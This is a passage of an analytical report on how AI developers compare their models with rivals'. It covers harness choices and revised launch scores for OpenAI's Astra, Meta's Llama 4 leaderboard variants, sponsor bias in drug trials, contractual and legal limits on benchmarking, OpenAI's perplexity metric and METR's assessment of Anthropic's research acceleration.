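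OpenAI had complained about the standard harness five weeks before the launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth.

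This is a good argument, because customers who use OpenAI's own products get these features, and a test without them understates what they can buy. ARC Prize argues, also with good reason, that an interface shared by all models allows a like-for-like comparison and that a future AGI ought to be able to manage with it. A specially built harness can also contain much of the intelligence that the test is supposed to measure. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's two settings are much more general than that harness and contain no advice about the games.

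The problem is that OpenAI's launch table puts scores from different harnesses in a single row for ARC-AGI-3, with 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, and Sol's comes from the standard harness, which OpenAI had criticised in July. The Opus 5 score presumably comes from the standard harness too, because ARC Prize didn't announce that it would report results from both harnesses until it tested Astra. Astra leads Opus 5 by about 70 points in OpenAI's table but by about 32 in the standard harness, so more than half of the lead in the table comes from the choice of harness.

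OpenAI's footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, but doesn't say that the other models in the row did not. Readers missed this, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without a caveat. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level, so 30.2% should not be taken as the most Claude could do.

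Astra did improve on Sol, scoring 62.7% to Sol's 7.8% in the same harness. If Sol's score on the private games had also roughly tripled with OpenAI's settings, it would have reached about 22%, still far below Astra's 99.9%. An honest comparison would have needed one more line. ARC Prize now labels the harness for every result.

### Which run: the launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI changed several scores in the same launch post during the hours after it went online. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared copies saved by an internet archive on 3 September with the post as it stood the next evening. The last column below comes from a copy of the post that appears to be even later.

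| Score | 3 September, 2:23 pm | 3 September, about 5:20 pm | 4 September, evening | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
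| OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 pm Eastern time and then withdrawn it. It told Forlini first that a bug in its publishing system was the cause, then an internet outage, and finally something it couldn't disclose but that was unrelated to the scores. Most readers therefore saw the 5:20 version first, in which Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics was twice as large as in the original.

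OpenAI explained the new numbers by saying that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the figures were its "best estimate of available model performance". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini he wasn't surprised, because all of these things are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, pointing out that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and that better numbers help its marketing.

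According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the mathematics test has 43 problems. Two are public, and Epoch normally reports scores on the other 41. OpenAI's percentages each correspond to a whole number of problems out of 41. Fable 5.1 solved 36 in the first version, 32 in the second and 34 in the third, while Astra solved 40 in all three.

With so few problems, every score is uncertain. The standard error for a model near 83% is

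√(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.059,

or about 6 points. A model that scored 83% on these problems could easily score 77% or 89% on another equally hard set. In an earlier post about the old version of the test, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch described a lead of one problem as not statistically significant.

That standard error isn't quite enough to tell whether chance could explain the revision, because two runs on the same problems differ only on those the model solves some of the time. If Fable 5.1 had ten such problems and solved each half the time, the number solved would differ by four or more between two runs about one time in nine. Chance is a possible explanation, but a different effort setting seems at least as likely.

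All three Fable figures presumably came from Epoch's own runs, because they fit the full private set and OpenAI had access to only some of the Tier 4 problems in the spring. Forlini also reports that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards. If Epoch's runs used different effort settings, OpenAI's rule of reporting the maximum would have required it to use 87.8% from the start. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Epoch had measured 88% for the older Fable 5 at maximum effort, so 78% for its successor also looks odd.

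The revision mattered more than ten points might suggest. Astra and Fable 5.1 faced the same problems, so the comparison depends only on the problems that exactly one of them solved. Suppose, in Astra's favour, that it solved everything Fable 5.1 did. With Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, Astra leads by four problems. If the models were equally good, the same model would solve all four by chance one time in eight. With Fable 5.1 at 78%, the lead is eight problems, and the chance is one in 128. By lowering Fable 5.1's score, OpenAI made an inconclusive lead convincing, though Astra's score stayed the same.

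The evidence that OpenAI did this on purpose is fairly weak. Forlini names eight scores that changed after the first version. Besides the five in the table, Astra gained 0.2 points on a coding test, and two Claude models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a medical benchmark. Four of the eight changes made Astra look better against another model, and four made it look worse. TNW concluded that the pattern "runs mostly one way", which is true of the most eye-catching changes but not of the full list. OpenAI also reversed the largest changes. Disorganization would explain a lot of this, and there was some. OpenAI's Japanese post lists 90.2% for Fable 5 in mathematics, while the English post lists 87.8%, a difference of one problem.

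OpenAI's explanations are less reassuring than the numbers because they support different scores. The company told Forlini it might restore Sol's 5.5% on ExploitBench because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. A footnote in the later copy says instead that the 5.5% resulted from a limit of 300 turns that real customers wouldn't face. That is a reason to prefer 11.5%, but the table uses 5.5%. The lower number makes Astra's 39.0% on the same test look like a sevenfold improvement instead of a threefold one.

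Another change looks like a switch between effort settings. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is exactly ARC Prize's score at maximum effort. The published figure matches the score at high effort, which was higher. Both scores are real, and the 1.3-point difference hardly matters, but only the higher one supported OpenAI's claim of 99.9%.

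Readers could detect all this only because an archive had saved the page several times in one afternoon. Chen suggested that companies should say what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score, which would have taken OpenAI a few lines of text. Reuel and Hardy had a similar complaint about Astra's system card, which doesn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise.

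### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

OpenAI swapped one run for another, and in 2025 Meta went further by swapping models. Meta released Llama 4 that April with a high score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LM Arena that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The technology news site BetaKit reported that Meta had entered a version optimised for human preference, not the version it released. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Branford and Kraft recount that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

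This kind of substitution can produce a table of scores for a model that doesn't exist. If one version scores 80 for conversation and 60 for coding, and another scores 60 and 80, the developer can print 80 for both. Each score is accurate for one of the versions, but no customer can get both from the same one. An outsider can detect this by running the released model on every test. The same check is worth doing for any launch score that nobody else has reproduced.

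*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, found that a few companies could test many private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, publish the best one and withdraw the scores of the rest. One company tested 27 variants before it released a model that took second place. BetaKit identifies the company as Meta and the model as Llama 4.

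Part of this is ordinary product development, because a company should try several versions and sell the one people like best. The bias comes from using the same votes to pick the winner and to report its score. If all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a random error of about 10 Elo points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high. The chosen model would then appear to win roughly 53% of votes against an equally good rival. This advantage is small, but it applies against every rival, and scores at the top of a leaderboard are often close. Scoring the chosen model only on new votes would remove the bias.

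The paper also found that two companies had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Each company got more than 50 times as much as the average open model. The researchers estimated that training on such data could raise performance on a related test by up to 112%, so besides picking their best results, the larger companies may also have learned what the site's voters like.

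LM Arena denied treating some companies unfairly. It listed what it called factual errors in the paper and said its policy of allowing tests before release had been public for some time. Cohere also has a stake in the dispute, since its model ranked 19th when BetaKit wrote about the study. But LM Arena's reply mainly addresses whether everyone had the same opportunity. A company that enters 27 variants and publishes one still gets an inflated score, even if all its competitors could have done the same.

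After the Llama 4 episode, LM Arena updated its policy and said that Meta's conduct didn't match what it expected from developers. The researchers wanted it to go further by capping private variants, banning the withdrawal of scores, sampling models more fairly and publishing a record of the models it removes. The ban on withdrawing scores would help readers most, because they could then see how many attempts a developer made to get the winning score.

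### The same problem in drug trials

Medical researchers have documented much the same thing. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. Drug companies had sponsored 33 of the 42 reports, and the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the studies. Some of the results formed a circle, with each drug beating the next when its own maker paid for the trial, so the sponsors' wins can't all be explained by their drugs being better.

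Heres and colleagues traced the possible bias to design choices, and most of them have a close counterpart in AI:

- Dose, and how fast doctors raise it. A rival drug works badly at too low a dose and causes more side effects if the dose rises too quickly. Reasoning effort and the harness play this part for a model.
- Which patients enter the trial. A sponsor can choose patients who suit its drug, much as a developer can choose benchmarks that suit its model.
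- Statistics and methods. For AI, these include the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals.
- Reporting and wording. A summary can stress the outcomes on which the sponsor's drug won, as OpenAI's launch posts do when they leave a defeat for the tables at the bottom.

AI developers probably don't favour themselves as consistently as those sponsors did, since many of their tables include a rival's win. But many of those wins were already public, so the comparison with sponsors makes developers look somewhat fairer than they are. The fairest test would use Heres and colleagues' method, taking pairs of models that both developers had compared on the same benchmark and checking whether the winner depends on who published the result. That would be difficult with launch posts because developers have so few benchmarks in common.

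## What keeps a rival's models out of a test?

A developer may leave a rival's model out of a test because it lacks the access the test requires. Some tests need only a paid account with the rival, but others need parts of the model, or records of the rival's work, that the rival shows to almost nobody. Contracts and laws also restrict testing, although they explain fewer missing scores than one might expect.

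### What each measurement needs

The table covers closed models, whose makers keep the model files private. Most leading American models are closed. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Measurement | What the tester needs | Can a competitor get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark | Access to the released model | Usually |
| Log-perplexity, the average error in predicting a text's next token | The probability the model gave to each correct token | Rarely |
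| Strength of the base model, before later training | The base model itself | Only if the maker agrees |
| Dangerous capabilities | A version with relaxed safeguards | Only if the maker agrees |
| How much AI speeds up the maker's own research | Internal records and unreleased models | No |

Log-perplexity is hard to measure from outside because a chatbot's answer shows which word the model chose, not how likely it thought the correct one was. If the model gave the correct next word a probability of 0.05, its error on that word is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A tester who can't see the probability would have to ask for the next word repeatedly and count how often the correct one came up. Estimating 0.05 to within about a tenth of its value takes about 1,900 attempts. For a text of 100,000 words, that could mean 190 million requests.

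Developers have a reason to hide the probabilities their models assign to possible outputs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outsiders can use these probabilities to infer details of a model's design, and that the probabilities also make ordinary benchmarks less noisy. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of picking the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A tester who can read the probabilities gets 0.7 immediately, while one who can't needs about 84 attempts to get a standard error of 5 percentage points. Because a developer can see its own model's probabilities but often not a rival's, it often gets a more precise score for its own model with fewer attempts.

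A base model only continues text. Later training turns it into an assistant and changes its probabilities, so even a rival that sold access to its assistant's probabilities wouldn't reveal how strong its base model was. Companies can get around this lack of access by cooperating. After OpenAI published prediction errors for its own base models, Microsoft reported one for a Microsoft base model on the same private test text. According to thezvi, Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use that text, and its model split text into tokens the same way OpenAI's did.

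Bucknall and colleagues recommend that evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the maker hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. A competitor that has only the public version could try to jailbreak it, but OpenAI's business terms forbid customers from bypassing its safeguards. A test of the public version therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. This matters less for the provision in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework on risky releases by rivals, because it concerns rivals with weak safeguards, whose public models would refuse less.

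How much a rival's models speed up its research is the hardest thing for a competitor to measure. METR struggled to judge this at Anthropic even with a private report and internal data, neither of which a competitor has.

Testers who download an open-weight model can read its probabilities and remove many of its safeguards. Sometimes the maker also publishes the base model. But testers still can't see how much the model helps its maker's researchers.

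The tester also has secrets to protect. When a developer runs a private benchmark on a rival's model, it usually sends the questions to the rival's computers. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. Their example is OpenAI's o3, which ARC Prize tested only on its "semi-private" puzzles, withholding the fully private set. A developer that has spent months writing a secret test therefore has an innocent reason not to run it on competitors' models. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise not to train on what business customers submit (unless, in OpenAI's case, the customer agrees), but a competitor would have to trust that promise.

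### What the contracts forbid

Large developers restrict what competitors may do with their models, in slightly different words:

- Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not access its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".
- The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars customers from using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with some exceptions. OpenAI's current business agreement dates from 1 January 2026, and OpenAI's consumer terms of the same date include a similar ban.
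- Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* rules out using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services".
- xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, goes further in one respect. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibits using output to train any AI system, competing or not, unless the customer's order form allows it.

None of these restrictions stops a customer from measuring a model and publishing the score. But if Google runs a coding test on Claude, finds that Claude is better at fixing old software, and then trains Gemini to catch up, it may have accessed Claude "to build a competing product." OpenAI's wording seems a little more lenient, because it restricts the use of the model's output. A developer that keeps only the final score has used very little of the output, while one that studies thousands of the rival's answers to improve its own model is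 much closer to violating the terms.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared five developers' terms as of November 2025. It found that the restrictions, including those for researchers, differed widely in how strict and specific they were.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also bars each side from using the other's name in its marketing materials without written permission. Read literally, that could cover a competitor's launch table with "OpenAI" at the top of a column. The clause is presumably there to stop companies from advertising each other as customers or partners, and OpenAI's rivals have kept naming its models in their tables.

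The most realistic penalty for breaking these terms is losing access. Anthropic generally caps damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, so a company that only ran benchmarks wouldn't owe much. But Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes is building a competing product, and it can end the contract for no reason with 30 days' notice. SpaceXSI can also end its contracts with 30 days' notice.

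### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 1 August, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, the magazine WIRED first reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's models on coding, creative writing and responses to sensitive prompts, such as ones about self-harm. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the GPT-5 launch.

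OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems is standard in the industry. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, called Anthropic's decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic didn't dispute that such testing is normal. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes WIRED's report that Anthropic's spokesman promised OpenAI would keep API access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

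Anthropic appears to have kept that promise, or at least OpenAI found a way to continue testing. The two companies published the results of their joint safety tests later that month, although they may have run the tests before the cutoff. In 2026 OpenAI published scores for Claude that it had measured itself.

Still, benchmarking and product development are hard to separate. According to WIRED's report, as quoted by Slashdot, the comparisons helped OpenAI adjust its own models. Most companies test a competitor's product for that reason, and it is also a step in building a competing one. If Anthropic enforced its terms broadly enough to cover such testing, it would ban the benchmarking it calls standard practice. It therefore has to permit some of this testing, and competitors can't be sure which.

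A developer that depends on a rival's permission might hesitate to publish something embarrassing about that rival. There is no public evidence that OpenAI held back in this way, and its launch posts have included many tests that Claude lost. Anthropic offered to let OpenAI keep benchmarking Claude even after accusing it of a breach, so the dispute is weak evidence that contracts keep rivals out of ordinary benchmarks.

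### Licences that forbid publishing a score

Some database companies have banned people from publishing benchmarks of their products. In 1982 David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill wrote a database benchmark, tested several products and published the results. Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt later told eWeek that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, had telephoned the head of his department. Oracle then added such a ban to its licence, and other companies copied the term, which became known as the DeWitt clause.

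A typical clause lets customers run any test but requires the vendor's permission to publish the result. *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) quotes Microsoft's version, which barred customers from disclosing benchmark results for its SQL Server database "without Microsoft's prior written approval". A vendor can then approve the flattering results and refuse the rest. Such clauses are a major reason published comparisons often don't name the databases, as Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) explains.

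Under the clause, the company that did badly suppresses the result, while the tester, who would usually be suspected of hiding a missing score, may be eager to publish it. But a tester whose own product lost to a rival's could also use the rival's licence as an excuse for not publishing.

Vendors have some reason to restrict benchmarks, because a competitor can make a database look slow by leaving it on poor settings, much as an AI developer can make a rival's model look weak by running it in a poor harness. But a ban on publication suppresses careful tests along with careless ones. In 2021 Databricks replaced its own ban with a clause that lets anyone publish a benchmark of its product, but requires a competitor that does so to let Databricks publish benchmarks of the competitor's product in return. When Databricks published a poor result for its rival Snowflake that year, Snowflake quickly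 responded with its own figures and said that anyone could repeat the test for about $300. Responding with a repeatable test seems a much better remedy for an unfair comparison than a ban.

Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* announced that the database company PlanetScale was dropping its clause restricting comparative benchmarks, and said that many cloud vendors still restrict them. According to *DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, customers need Google's written consent to publish benchmark results for its Cloud Spanner database.

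At least one AI company, the coding-tool maker Cognition, also has a DeWitt clause. Its *Enterprise Terms of Service* forbid customers to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". If OpenAI or Anthropic adopted and enforced such a clause, rivals who bought access could no longer publish reruns, and launch tables would rely even more on each company's self-reported results.

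### Models that rivals can't buy

A competitor can't test a model that isn't for sale, even with a valid contract. OpenAI and Google, for example, could copy Anthropic's scores for Claude Mythos Preview but couldn't check them, while Anthropic could test their released models alongside its own.

Companies also publish figures for models that nobody outside has used. OpenAI's published prediction errors, for example, included one for an internal model stronger than GPT-6.2. The same will be true of any figures Anthropic publishes for a newer model while its November pause on general releases lasts.

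Early access may not help, because it usually comes with conditions. SpaceXSI treats its non-public test versions as confidential information, so a customer who tested one couldn't simply publish its score.

Comparing an internal model with a rival's released one can mislead developers about who is ahead, even if they are all honest. Suppose two companies are level, each gaining one point a month on some index, and each keeps its newest model to itself for four months. Each would find its internal model four points ahead of the other's released one. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause applies only if another project comes close to AGI first, and neither company would conclude that the other had, even though both used accurate scores. To correct the error, each would have to guess how good the other's unreleased model was.

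### Did securities law keep Anthropic quiet?

After OpenAI published its prediction errors, several people called on Anthropic to do the same. thezvi joined them but suggested that American securities law might prevent this. Anthropic had listed its shares in November 2026, and thezvi said it was in a "quiet period" until 14 December. thezvi also cited Section 11 of the Securities Act, under which shareholders could ask "if Anthropic had that number why wasn't it in the S-1?" The S-1 is the document Anthropic filed for its listing.

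The law is less restrictive than this makes it sound. "Quiet period" is lawyers' shorthand for the time when a company selling new shares has to be careful that its public statements don't amount to an improper sales pitch. For a company joining a stock exchange, the last part usually runs for 25 days after the offering begins. Companies can still talk about their products, because the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 169 protects factual business information of a kind they have regularly released before, as long as it is meant for people such as customers and not for investors. Benchmark scores in a launch post should easily fit that description. A new measure of progress in training fits it less well, because Anthropic had never published it and investors would study it closely.

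Section 11 lets buyers of the shares sue if the S-1, when it took effect, contained an important false statement or left out an important fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. It applies to that document, so a figure Anthropic published in December couldn't itself violate Section 11, but it might be evidence that something was missing in November. If Anthropic had left out something it was obliged to include, though, it would already be liable, and staying silent would only make the omission harder to discover. The risk would be much lower if Anthropic first measured the number after the S-1 took effect.

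The law gives Anthropic's lawyers a reason to advise caution, but it doesn't seem to forbid publication, and thezvi was unsure how serious the risk was. Microsoft, a public company, published its figure, though it had no recent listing to defend. The legal explanation also covers only a few weeks, and Anthropic hadn't published such a figure before then either.

Securities law can also lead a company to disclose more, because the company can be sued for what it omits. Anthropic, for example, said in its November filing to investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

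### What competition law allows

Competition law gives a developer little reason to leave a rival's scores out of the comparison table it publishes when launching a model. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. A developer that buys access to a rival's released model, tests it and publishes the score hasn't made an agreement with the rival about how they compete.

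Private exchanges are riskier. If OpenAI and Google told each other the scores and release dates of their next models, and neither had anything impressive coming, each could delay its release or keep its prices up without fear of losing customers. Courts and regulators worry about this kind of exchange, especially in a market with few sellers. Publishing the scores is usually safer because customers and smaller competitors can use them too. Exchanging access for safety tests, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, also seems much easier to defend than exchanging launch plans.

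An agreement based on the scores would raise a harder legal problem. Altman has said he hopes developers can agree on common limits, but limiting how capable a model may be also limits what its maker can sell. The companies would argue that safety justified the agreement, but American courts may not accept that. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Developers that want binding limits would probably need the backing of a law or a regulator.

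Advertising law is more relevant to launch tables. In the United States, the Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor over false or misleading claims about its products in advertising. A developer that isn't sure it tested a rival's model properly therefore has both a legal and a scientific reason to leave the score out. The legal reason is strongest when the rival did badly, because a company is unlikely to sue over a table that shows its own model winning.

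## What goes wrong when only one developer's models are scored?

Measurements that need a base model or internal research records usually come from the developer and cover only its own models. In autumn 2026, OpenAI reported how well its base models predict code, Anthropic reported how much of its research its model Claude was leading, and METR reported how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. These figures were more revealing than most benchmark tables published at model launches, and people soon used them to argue about how fast the whole industry should develop AI. But that argument also depends on other developers, and each figure covers only one.

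### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He describes a base model as a compressor, because a program that predicts a text well can also store it in very little space. OpenAI's main measure of progress on base models is log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token.

To calculate it, a tester runs the model through a text, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages −ln p over all the tokens. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its log-perplexity is

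(0.105 + 0.693 + 1.609) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.80.

Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.2. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's test text is its own internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training. Pachocki links falling scores to new abilities:

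| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", which he can't predict |

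He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to pass it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He worries most that AI will start to discover better ways of training base models, perhaps as soon as 2027, and that safety research won't keep up. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set no first limit or date.

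People are worse at predicting the next token than even old, weak language models, so perplexity alone couldn't define the limits relative to human intelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed eight days later. Developers would also need tests that compare AI systems with people.

Every model Pachocki scored belongs to OpenAI. He could hardly have scored Claude or Gemini, since outsiders can't read the probabilities inside closed models. But OpenAI could have downloaded an open-weight base model and run it on its own computers without showing anyone its code. Microsoft had used one for comparison a month earlier. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reported Microsoft's claim that its new base model was 4 to 12 times as efficient to train as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base.

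The omission is probably innocent, because Pachocki was introducing a measure and disclosing OpenAI's own progress. Still, a score for even one open-weight model would have helped readers a lot. Researchers could have run the same model on public code and compared the two scores to see whether OpenAI's code is unusually easy or hard to predict.

### Why the numbers don't transfer

Developers split text into tokens in different ways. A model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step, so it tends to make a larger error per token even if it is just as good. To compare two models, a tester can convert their scores to bits per byte:

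bits per byte = (nats per token ÷ ln 2) ÷ bytes per token.

A nat is the unit that log-perplexity uses when the logarithm is natural, and dividing by ln 2 turns nats into bits. Suppose one developer's model scores 0.80 and its tokens average 4 bytes of the test text. A rival's model scores 0.72 with tokens of 3.5 bytes. The rival seems to be ahead, but the conversion gives

(0.80 ÷ 0.693) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.289 for the first model, and
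(0.72 ÷ 0.693) ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.297 for the rival.

The first model is slightly better. It could compress a megabyte of this text to about 36.1 kilobytes, while the rival's would need 37.1.

A single per-token limit would therefore treat developers differently. With a limit of 0.70, the developer with 4-byte tokens could train until its model reached 0.253 bits per byte. The developer with 3.5-byte tokens would have to stop at 0.289, when its model was only as good as the other developer's had been at 0.80 per token. A developer could also loosen its own limit by switching to longer tokens.

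This problem may even affect the comparison between OpenAI's own models. thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a new way of splitting text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens held 5% more text, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and the graph would understate the progress since GPT-4.

Converting to bits per byte doesn't make the test text neutral. OpenAI's engineers have their own habits, internal libraries and names for things. If OpenAI trains its models on other code by the same people, those models will score better on the test than an equally good outside model would. The same could happen if OpenAI's earlier models wrote some of the test code. In the example above, a 3% advantage of this kind would be enough to reverse the ranking.

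Testing models on code also favours developers that train on a lot of it. Pachocki acknowledges in a footnote that code is a poor test of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. A rival that concentrated on biology, say, could look weak for the same reason.

According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low score, which indicates good prediction, doesn't prove accuracy. If the test code contains a common bug, a model that predicts the bug gets a better score.

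The most serious omission is what developers do after training the base model. Pachocki says that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that time OpenAI developed its reasoning models, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons. A limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of this improvement. Two developers with equally good base models could also have finished systems with very different capabilities.

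Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of the code is unpredictable, such as an engineer's arbitrary choice of name, so even a perfect model would make some errors. If the minimum is 0.50, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of its avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.65, the same improvement removes 64%. Pachocki expects small gains to matter more as models approach the minimum. The minimum is different for every test text, so a rival that measured its models on its own code couldn't adopt OpenAI's thresholds even after converting the units.

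### Microsoft's score on OpenAI's test

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, soon reported that the company's MAI-2 Base had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test. He put it in the "same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July.

The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's private test and OpenAI's way of splitting text into tokens. The two companies are unusually close for competitors. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reported that Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and has a licence to its intellectual property until 2032. OpenAI therefore presumably gave away less by sharing the test with Microsoft than it would have by sharing it with Google. Suleyman called the access "a special case" and said that comparisons between other developers would require different test data and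 might require bits per byte.

MAI-2 could provide the first outside check on Pachocki's thresholds. In OpenAI's own models, perplexity fell while computing power, later training and tools all improved, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain in mathematics came from better prediction, a problem thezvi also raises. Microsoft has used its own methods to build a base model with about the same score as Sol's. According to Exame, the company was still training it further in October. If the finished model does about as well as Sol at mathematics and cybersecurity, that will support the idea that perplexity predicts capabilities across developers. If it does much worse, the cause may be Microsoft's later training, or the thresholds may apply only to OpenAI's models.

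The 0.819 figure may also understate MAI-2's ability a little, because Microsoft was testing it on another company's code. And the result provides no information about Anthropic or Google, the two rivals that matter most for OpenAI's position at the frontier.

### METR's report on Anthropic

An outside evaluator can also end up measuring only one developer. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

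METR called its access "unprecedented". According to the passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic provided:

- benchmark scores for models it hadn't released
- records of how efficiently it had trained its models, and how strong they were at each stage of training
- figures for computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents
- surveys of its staff, internal documents and about 15 interviews

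In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR's main number comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, although it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

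Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October. thezvi points out that outsiders who plotted only the released models could still argue that the rate had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos.

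METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. Its best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of AI's effect on their own work. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

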